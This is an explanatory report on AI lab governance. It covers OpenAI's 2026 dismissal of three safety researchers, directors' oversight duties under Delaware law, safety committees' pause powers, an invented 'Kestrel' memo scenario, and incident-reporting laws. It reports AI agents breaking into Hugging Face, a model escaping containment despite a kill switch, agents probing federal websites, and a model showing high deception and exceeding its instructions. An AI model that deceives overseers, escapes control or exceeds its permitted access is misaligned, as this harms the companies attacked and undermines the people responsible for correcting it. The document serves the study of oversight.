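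The deleted messages can't show what anyone said. Somebody hiding a leak would turn on automatic deletion, but so would a careful person who wanted to limit what a phone thief could read. Redwood had worked with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it, so some contact with Redwood's staff would not have been strange. But none of this would have authorised Korbak or Balesni to discuss Astra's design.

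Korbak knew about the subject of the article because he had helped to find out why models of Astra's class were harder to monitor than earlier ones. He therefore had the opportunity to leak, as presumably did many of his colleagues. The three also had a visible motive for criticising the design, since they had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems open to scrutiny. They deny being the source and say they do not know who was.

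### Three dismissals, three explanations

When the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, OpenAI said that three people had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", but did not say what the information was. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the allegation that they had given confidential material to an outside safety organisation came from the Journal's report. The company's quoted statement refers only in general terms to mishandling information outside its procedures.

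Each of the three has given a different explanation. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak answered that talking to METR was his job.

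Both sides could be right, because a lab can assign someone to work with an outside investigator and still object to a particular message, file or app. In their letter, the researchers concede that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood. Judging that claim requires knowing which rule OpenAI thinks he broke and whether it existed at the time.

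Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says the company accused her of accessing an executive's e-mail, although it had given her that access for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, with nothing to distinguish them. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

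Her account is the easiest of the three to check. OpenAI should have her request to IT, a log of which messages she opened, and her note to the executive. If those records match her account, the company punished her for reporting her own mistake, which would discourage other employees from reporting theirs. If the log shows that she opened a dozen sensitive messages, her account is not credible.

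Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says he did this in discussion with directors and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He therefore agrees that he sent material outside the company. The dispute, much like the one over Aschenbrenner's notes, is over whether he had permission and whether he removed enough sensitive detail. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's conclusion that OpenAI dismissed the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

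### The letter to the oversight bodies

On 8 October, a week after losing their jobs, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They explain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they chose these groups because the groups are responsible for overseeing safety at the company. OpenAI cannot have dismissed them for the letter, because they wrote it afterwards. As a complaint from former staff, it is a poor example of what happens when a current employee goes to the board.

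The closest thing to earlier escalation is Balesni's contact with directors, which he describes as part of his work. The letter also mentions a rumour that the three had shared a "board-level memo". They call this a mistaken assumption and say OpenAI never raised it with them. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals.

One of their three requests was that OpenAI keep its recent promises to outside auditors, including Altman's commitment on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.

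They also asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most capable models, and not to go ahead with anything that would further reduce that ability while it relies on monitoring for safety. They quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called this ability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Finally, they asked OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

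The letter doesn't ask for reinstatement or a review of the dismissals. This may have made it look less self-interested, but it left the SSC with nothing specific to decide about the three cases. A request for an outside lawyer to examine the evidence by the end of October would have been harder to answer with a general statement about culture. The letter does ask its recipients to share it widely inside OpenAI.

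### OpenAI's reply and the letter from Congress

OpenAI replied publicly the next day, saying it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That omission is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says OpenAI told him in person.

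This reply came from the company. The SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council do not appear to have answered publicly, though any of them could have done so privately. It would be useful to know whether the SSC saw the evidence before the dismissals, particularly because Balesni says directors knew about his work.

On 23 October the Wall Street Journal published its investigation, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). According to the Journal, the three had fought to let outsiders look at OpenAI's systems. Six days later 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

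The lawmakers' letter contains 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. According to Constantin, the lawmakers ask what the three shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also ask whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They had reason to press for complete answers, because OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar omitted the two employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face incident. But calling the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" presupposes part of what the questions are meant to establish. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, so by their own account they were not external whistleblowers.

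### Comparing the cases

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with directors before dismissal | Sent a security memo to a couple of them | Balesni says he discussed his work with some of them |
| Outside recipients | Three researchers | METR for Korbak; other outside parties for Balesni; Greenblatt, whom OpenAI suspected of receiving model designs |
| Material in dispute | Notes with a line about planning for 2027 or 2028 | Undisclosed; reports mention model designs, and Wang mentions an executive's e-mail |
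| Stated ground | A leak, by his account; OpenAI says only that his concerns were not the cause | Violating policies on sensitive information; "breach of trust" |
| Evidence for OpenAI | He agrees that he shared the notes | Disappearing messages; Wang agrees that she opened an e-mail |
| Evidence for the staff | His detailed account of a warning over the memo | Their separate accounts; OpenAI's lack of specifics |

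Aschenbrenner has a stronger claim than the three researchers to have faced retaliation for escalating a concern. He wrote to directors about security, and he says the company told him that this affected his punishment. OpenAI has denied the general charge of retaliation but has apparently never addressed that specific remark. The three researchers can't point to a comparable complaint before their dismissals. Their case rests on their record of pressing for openness and on OpenAI's refusal to say what they did.

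OpenAI dismissed three colleagues on one day for what seem to be three different offences, which is odd. An investigation into one leak could easily turn up unrelated violations, which would fit the pattern the company described. A company that wanted to be rid of three troublesome people could also search their phones and accounts until it found something on each of them. To tell which happened, a reviewer would need access to the company's records to see how OpenAI treats everyone else. The company's explanation looks much better if it has dismissed salespeople and engineers for the same things, but poor if dozens of employees use disappearing messages with outside friends, or still have access to an inbox they no longer need, and only these three lost their jobs.

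### Leaks as security failures

OpenAI's best argument is that a leak is a security incident, whoever causes it. A competitor gains as much from reading about a model's design in a newspaper as from stealing it, and the lab cannot take the information back. The hacker in 2023 took the same kind of technical discussion that an employee might share with a friend. The company also had a recent reason to worry about insiders in autumn 2026. Free Press Journal reported that, weeks before the dismissals, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

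The dismissed researchers accept some of this. Korbak and colleagues say the article about Astra undermined their work to get companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They don't explain how, but a leak meant to expose a dangerous practice can spread it, because a rival lab that reads about a better-performing, less readable design has an incentive to build one too.

The confidentiality argument applies only to information that leaves the company. Aschenbrenner's security memo went to directors, who can hardly oversee the company's security without knowing its weaknesses. If OpenAI warned him for sending it to them, confidentiality doesn't justify the warning. The company might have had a narrower complaint, such as that he sent a list of weaknesses by an insecure route, but neither side has described one.

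The argument also doesn't establish how severe the punishment should be. In 2023 OpenAI's executives decided that a stranger's theft of technical discussions was not serious enough to report to the FBI. A year later, if Aschenbrenner is right, the company treated one line about a planning date as sensitive enough to contribute to his firing. OpenAI can't easily argue that his disclosure was more dangerous than the theft, though a lab may hold its own staff to a stricter standard than it uses for reporting crimes, and OpenAI may have tightened its rules as its models improved.

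Contact with METR raises a different problem, because an outside investigation is worth little unless the investigator sees confidential material. OpenAI therefore had to want some of that material shared. A general rule against sharing secrets does not settle Korbak's case, where the relevant question is which material could be shared, by what route and with whose approval.

The company has a decent reason to say little in public, because describing a leaked secret can leak it again. It could still show the evidence to the SSC or an independent lawyer. It could also have given dismissed employees the allegation in writing, which Korbak says it did not do.

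### Unclear rules and silence

The researchers argue that if OpenAI can suddenly fire people for conduct that was normal last month, everyone there has to guess what is allowed. People who have to guess usually avoid anything that might be forbidden. An employee with clear evidence of a disaster may speak up whatever the risk, but someone with a half-formed worry, who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that mentioning it to METR will end their career, will probably keep quiet. Labs need to hear half-formed worries because those arrive early. The OpenAI team that noticed agents leaving each other notes in May 2026 had only a half-formed worry.

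Both cases show how employees end up guessing what is allowed. Aschenbrenner defended his notes by saying that everyone shared documents like that, and Korbak and colleagues also appeal to the norms of the time. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Managers can ignore even a clear written policy for years, which leaves employees who follow the custom at risk when the company decides to enforce the policy. New staff mostly learn what is allowed by watching their colleagues.

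The way OpenAI investigated may deter people more than the dismissals do. An employee who expects the security team to ask for their phone has to consider everything on it, including messages to a lawyer, a regulator or a doctor. The three were apparently asked rather than forced to hand over their chats, but an employer's request is hard to decline during a leak inquiry, when refusing might look like guilt.

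The number of people who fall silent is unknown. The letter says that former colleagues have become afraid, but it was written by people who had left the company and have an interest in saying so. *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (The Star, 2024) covers the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, which is older evidence that fear was widespread enough for people to organise against it. By that August, Senator Grassley was also pressing the company to show that it was not silencing employees, according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024).

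Many OpenAI employees, however, continued to voice concerns. Grassley's letter cited a report that employees had objected to the rushed testing of the GPT-4 Omni model in spring 2024, just after Aschenbrenner's dismissal. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In 2026 two employees e-mailed executives about monitoring, and 394 signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which asked for government support in slowing automated AI development. The strongest counterevidence comes from the three researchers themselves, who write that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of their dismissal. If so, Aschenbrenner's dismissal had not silenced OpenAI's safety staff more than two years later.

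That is evidence against a general collapse of candour, but it covers only the people who spoke, and nobody can count the memos that employees decided not to send. The 2026 dismissals may also frighten people more than the 2024 one did, because they involved three people at once, two of whom had been working with outsiders on an investigation that OpenAI had requested.

Clearer rules would help both OpenAI and its staff. Before an outside investigation starts, the company could list what employees may share, give them a messaging account that keeps records, and name someone who can approve exceptions within a day. Employees who followed the rules would then have proof, and anyone who moved the conversation to disappearing messages would have trouble claiming confusion. But a clear rule can still be a bad one. If OpenAI let staff speak to METR only with a company lawyer on the call, for example,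 METR would learn much less.

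## What directors should do with a report

Directors who receive a memo like Aschenbrenner's can no longer claim ignorance, and that changes their legal position. OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have held since 1996 that directors must try in good faith to learn about serious trouble and must respond when they learn of it.

### The duty of oversight

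The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. In *In re Caremark* (1996), the judge approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. He wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. But he called a claim that directors failed to do this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win.

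Delaware's Supreme Court set the test for when directors breach their duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Either way, a shareholder who sues must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and not just that they were careless. Most Delaware companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but the law does not let them do so for bad faith.

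For two decades these suits nearly always failed. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court revived one against the directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule that managers pass such reports up. Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was no substitute for a board-level system to monitor food safety, a risk that could destroy the company. The case later settled for $60 million.

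The Boeing case is closer to a frontier lab's situation, because the directors had a warning before the second disaster. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders sue on both theories. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees' safety complaints did not reach the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash the board accepted management's assurances and treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings did not establish that the directors had done wrong, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true.

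The SolarWinds case shows how much poor oversight the law tolerates. Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's software, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but neither reported to the full board on it in the two years before the attack came to light. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit against the directors in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. The shareholders could not show that earlier internal warnings had reached the directors, and the Chancery judge did not think a weak reporting system amounted to bad faith. He also noted that SolarWinds was the victim of a crime and that the directors had not let the company break the law.

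On that reasoning, shareholders would struggle to sue over a theft of model weights. They would have a better case over agents that attacked other companies, especially if the lab had also broken a legal duty. SB 53 helps them, since a large developer that breaks its published safety framework now breaks the law. But Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI published a separate framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. That framework leaves out a promise in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger. Directors who let management ignore that promise might be acting badly without letting the company break the law.

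A memo to a director supplies the proof that the SolarWinds shareholders lacked, that the board knew. This gives directors a reason to avoid knowing, but under *Marchand* that is risky too. The safest course is to respond. In 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against McDonald's directors over sexual harassment at the company because they had acted on the warnings, even if imperfectly. In an earlier ruling in the same case, it held that officers also owe a duty of oversight and must report serious warning signs in their own area upwards. A security chief who suppresses an alert may therefore face more legal risk than the directors who never saw it.

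### What public-benefit status changes

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies that state a public purpose in their charter. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. A director can therefore vote to delay a profitable model without having to argue that the delay will pay for itself.

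The law allows directors to make that choice but does little to require it. It protects almost any balance struck by informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the damage OpenAI's agents did, but not for weighing the public benefit badly.

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it restructured. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. This rules out the argument that OpenAI must ship in October because investors expect it, though a director could still argue that delay harms humanity by withholding useful technology.

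The attorneys general of California and Delaware enforce these commitments. California can take disputes to a San Francisco court, and senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet its attorney general's office every quarter. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit." Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the rule applies.

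### Who can order a halt

| Lab | Who oversees it | Power to pause or delay | Own staff or advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The SSC, a committee of the nonprofit foundation's board | Can halt a release; its power over training is less clear | No staff publicly known; the foundation can call on company personnel |
| Anthropic | Its board, with directors chosen partly by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board can order either; the trust can act only through its choice of directors | The board can hire advisers; little is public about the trust's support |
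| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board | General power over the whole company | Can hire advisers; the AI safety councils consist of employees |
| Meta | Meta's board | General power over the whole company | Can hire advisers |
| xAI | SpaceX's board | General power over the whole company | Can hire advisers |

OpenAI's committee has the most explicit powers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

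Neither agreement mentions stopping a training run. This is a serious gap because the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release. The committee could reasonably argue that it can stop training anyway, because its remit covers model development as well as deployment, and OpenAI promised the California Attorney General a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Management could answer that the phrase "up to and including" makes halting a release the strongest measure available. The contract would probably settle the question, but it isn't public. The committee should get management's written agreement that its authority covers training before it needs to stop anything.

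The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as the company's directors. That protects him from being left out when management informs the directors, but it doesn't help if management tells none of them.

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said management had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than listen, though Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

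The same critics found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time, so they probably depend on company employees to tell them what an incident means. But the California agreement requires the company to give the foundation the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for two or three engineers who report to Kolter, and the company would have trouble refusing.

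Almost all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of those who would settle such a dispute have duties to both sides. OpenAI agreed to have a second foundation-only director within a year of completing its restructuring in late October 2025, and it had not named one when the critics wrote in September 2026. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

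Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can select and remove a growing number of directors, up to a majority. Although the trust cannot order a pause itself, it can choose directors who would. This power is useful over months, but not during an incident. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

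Anthropic's board can stop a training run or a release under its ordinary authority over the company, but it no longer has a firm policy to cite. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled this back in February 2026. When OpenAI paused that August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An Anthropic director who received a memo disputing that judgment by management would have to test the judgment without a rule for when to stop.

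The other three labs belong to larger companies, whose boards also oversee search advertising, social networks or rockets. Alphabet's founders together control a majority of its votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta and Musk does at SpaceX. A director at any of these companies can demand answers, hire an expert and vote for a pause, but the controlling shareholders can eventually replace a board that insists on pausing. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases don't bind its directors.

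Oversight suits have still had some effect at these companies. In 2025, Alphabet settled a shareholder suit over antitrust violations by agreeing to create a board committee for risk and compliance. The same year, Meta's directors settled a suit over Facebook's privacy failures for $190 million, on the second day of trial. Neither case concerned AI models. If one of these boards never put frontier AI safety on its agenda, and one of the company's models then caused a disaster, a shareholder's lawyer would certainly cite *Marchand*.

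### How OpenAI's directors missed things in 2023

Toner, the former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Her account can only apply to the outside directors, because Altman and two other executives were also on the board and obviously knew. Altman has said that he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events.

Executives may honestly have thought ChatGPT was too minor to bring to the board. OpenAI launched it as a research preview, it used a type of model already available to developers, and few people there expected it to become famous. If so, the directors' mistake was to let management decide what counted as important, and a rule requiring notice of every public release would have fixed it.

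The test in India is harder to excuse. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on some users in India without that approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that an employee told one of OpenAI's directors about the breach in the hallway, as the director was leaving a long board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it.

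Directors should not have to depend on a chance hallway conversation with an employee to learn of a breach. This breach happened at a partner company, so it may have been unclear who at OpenAI had to report it. But the joint safety board existed to approve such tests, and a rule could have required it to tell OpenAI's directors whenever a company bypassed it.

The third dispute concerns what Altman told colleagues about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that he had been dishonest about whether it needed a safety review. At trial, Musk's lawyer put the same allegation to David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct if the allegation were true, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. He was applying a legal standard to facts that Musk's side had supplied, so his answer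 doesn't show that Altman lied.

Reporting rules don't work well when a chief executive misleads the board, because most reports pass through the chief executive's staff. Directors need at least one other source of information, such as the safety board's own records. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, making it almost impossible for directors to know how well those processes were working.

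A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's next board concluded that it stemmed from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. That is compatible with the directors' complaints, because they might have had no objection to GPT-4 itself but decided they couldn't rely on what they heard about it.

### Decisions after the Hugging Face incident

The SSC's documented role in the response to the July 2026 break-in is oversight. OpenAI wrote that the committee was overseeing the company's review, that management was regularly briefing it on the new restrictions and their impact, and that management would go over the completed review with the committee and the SAG. None of this shows that the committee ordered anything or how hard it pressed executives.

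The pauses look like management's decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company was also holding back its largest planned training run. The announcement uses "we" throughout, and neither it nor OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published eight days later, mentions the committee.

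The break-in was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August OpenAI had determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), though it said the incident had made them more urgent. A director would want to know which problem each restriction addressed, because that determines what evidence would justify lifting it.

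OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on 3 September with stronger protections. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain objected that the Preparedness Framework still did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had promised to update the framework, but the group thought the company was improvising in the meantime.

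On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again later that week. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

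On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Ray reports that OpenAI would not release the model, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay.

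Beaumont attributes the decision to security concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. If that is right, escalation worked in this case, because staff raised a concern about a model due out in October and somebody with authority acted on it before the launch. Beaumont does not mention the board playing any part. This delay cannot be one of Kolter's two formal delays, because he testified before it happened.

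The SSC matters most when executives want to go ahead, so the decisions to examine are the restart on 28 August and the release of GPT-6 Astra six days later. It isn't public whether the committee formally approved either decision, what evidence it saw, or whether any member objected. Directors have little to add when executives choose caution, so it would not be alarming if the committee had stayed out of the decisions to stop.

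Directors also need to know which executive to question. 凤凰网's *OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reports that employees told the New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. A committee that heard only from Altman would get a second-hand account.

### Handling the memo

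In the invented Kestrel memo, an employee asks the chair of a safety committee to pause an agent test after an unexplained connection to an outside server. The chair should first secure the evidence, because the employee cannot open the log that could settle the question, and many systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks. Within an hour or so, the chair should instruct the company's top lawyer in writing to preserve the firewall's change log, the case record with its edit history, and the testing team's messages. If the memo accuses the top lawyer, an outside law firm should do this instead. The head of testing should not hear about it until somebody outside the team has copies.

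The chair should then speak to the author the same day, with no manager in the room. An employee whose boss is listening will probably describe the facts more mildly than the memo did. The committee can bring its own lawyer, who should explain that they represent the committee and not the author. Useful questions include what evidence would change the author's mind and whether anyone told them to drop the matter. The chair should speak separately to the head of testing soon afterwards, since the severity level may have been lowered for a good reason that the author never learned.

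Most directors can't read a firewall log, so they need an engineer who can and who doesn't report to anyone involved. The engineer should determine only whether the agent opened the connection or a person opened it for maintenance. Finding an outside expert, agreeing terms and giving them access can take weeks, so a committee should have one under contract before any memo arrives. If it has to borrow an employee, it should pick one from another department and tell their manager that the work is confidential.

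The committee should decide on interim limits before the expert finishes. Pausing Kestrel would cause little disruption, and leaving it running could let an agent attack another company, so the chair should ask for the pause even if the harmless explanation seems more likely. Stopping all of the lab's research would be hard to justify with the same evidence. The order should specify what must stop, when the order expires, and who can lift it and on what evidence. It also helps if the committee's charter lets the chair act alone for 72 hours, because the emergency may be over before part-time directors can meet.

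Directors should also check that the halt happened, since OpenAI's staff missed one model in July when they were shutting down its whole family. The chair can ask the independent engineer to confirm from the system's own records that no Kestrel agents are running.

The minutes should record what the committee knew, whom it asked, what it decided and why, including any dissent. This matters just as much if the committee decides not to pause. In *Marchand* the court drew its conclusions partly from minutes that recorded no discussion of food safety. A short, honest note that the directors considered the risk and judged it small would protect them far better than no record, and would help the next committee if the problem came back.

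The author needs an answer within a few days, even a partial one. The chair might write that the test is on hold, that an engineer is checking the log, and that the committee will write again by a certain date. If some findings are confidential, the chair should say so. An employee who hears nothing may reasonably conclude that the memo was ignored, and take the matter to a regulator or a reporter.

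Finally, the committee should watch for retaliation against the report's author for about a year. By Aschenbrenner's account, months passed between his memo and his dismissal, so a check the following week would have missed it. The committee should tell the chief executive in writing that it must review any plan to discipline, demote or dismiss the author before the plan takes effect. It should also ask the author directly after three, six and twelve months whether anything has changed.

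A company should still be able to dismiss an employee who has written a report, because someone who writes a good memo can also leak secrets. But if directors have seen the evidence before the dismissal, the company can say so. OpenAI has not said this about the three researchers it dismissed in 2026.

### The case against going round management

Many experienced directors would dislike parts of this procedure. A board hires a chief executive to run the company, and if it also instructs engineers directly, they soon have two bosses. Directors who visit a few days a year also lack context. A memo gives one side, often from someone who has just lost an argument, and a director may not know that the writer has repeatedly predicted disaster before. If writing to the board works, other employees will do it over budgets and promotions. Managers may then become guarded with their own staff, and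 the board could end up knowing less.

OpenAI's history supports this view to some extent. In November 2023 its outside directors collected executives' complaints about Altman in secret, removed him without warning, and gave the staff almost no explanation. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the people affected by the decision didn't trust them, partly because they had acted in secret.

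But those directors bypassed management to replace the chief executive, while a director with the Kestrel memo only wants to find out whether it is true. The director can hear an employee and read a log without taking any decision away from management. According to the shareholders, Boeing's directors relied on management's account after the first crash, which is what critics of this approach recommend.

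The stronger objection is to the pause, which does override a manager. The director should normally tell the chief executive about the memo within a day and ask them to order the pause. That keeps one person in charge and gives management a chance to correct a mistake. If the memo accuses the chief executive, or the chief executive refuses without a good reason, the committee should order the pause itself and tell the chief executive why.

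Trivial letters take up directors' time, but the committee can limit this by publishing a short list of what belongs with it, returning budget complaints without circulating them, and counting how many letters turn out to matter. A frontier lab's board that got 20 letters a year and found one serious problem would have spent its time well. If it got no letters, it should ask whether staff know the address, or whether they are deterred by what happened to the last person who used it.

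## Reporting an incident outside the company

California has required AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, but OpenAI apparently did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public in July anyway. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a company statement that OpenAI had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. A lab could probably have kept the incident quiet without breaking the state's AI law.

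### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, makes developers report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to, changes or copies a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
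- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

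The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of fundamental-rights law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets reporting deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, such as cyberattacks and the copying of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

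The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

| Law | What is reportable | Whom to tell | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering it | $1 million per violation |
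| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
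| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities rule | Material cybersecurity incident | The public, through an SEC filing | Four business days after deciding that it is material | No fixed amount; the SEC can seek fines |

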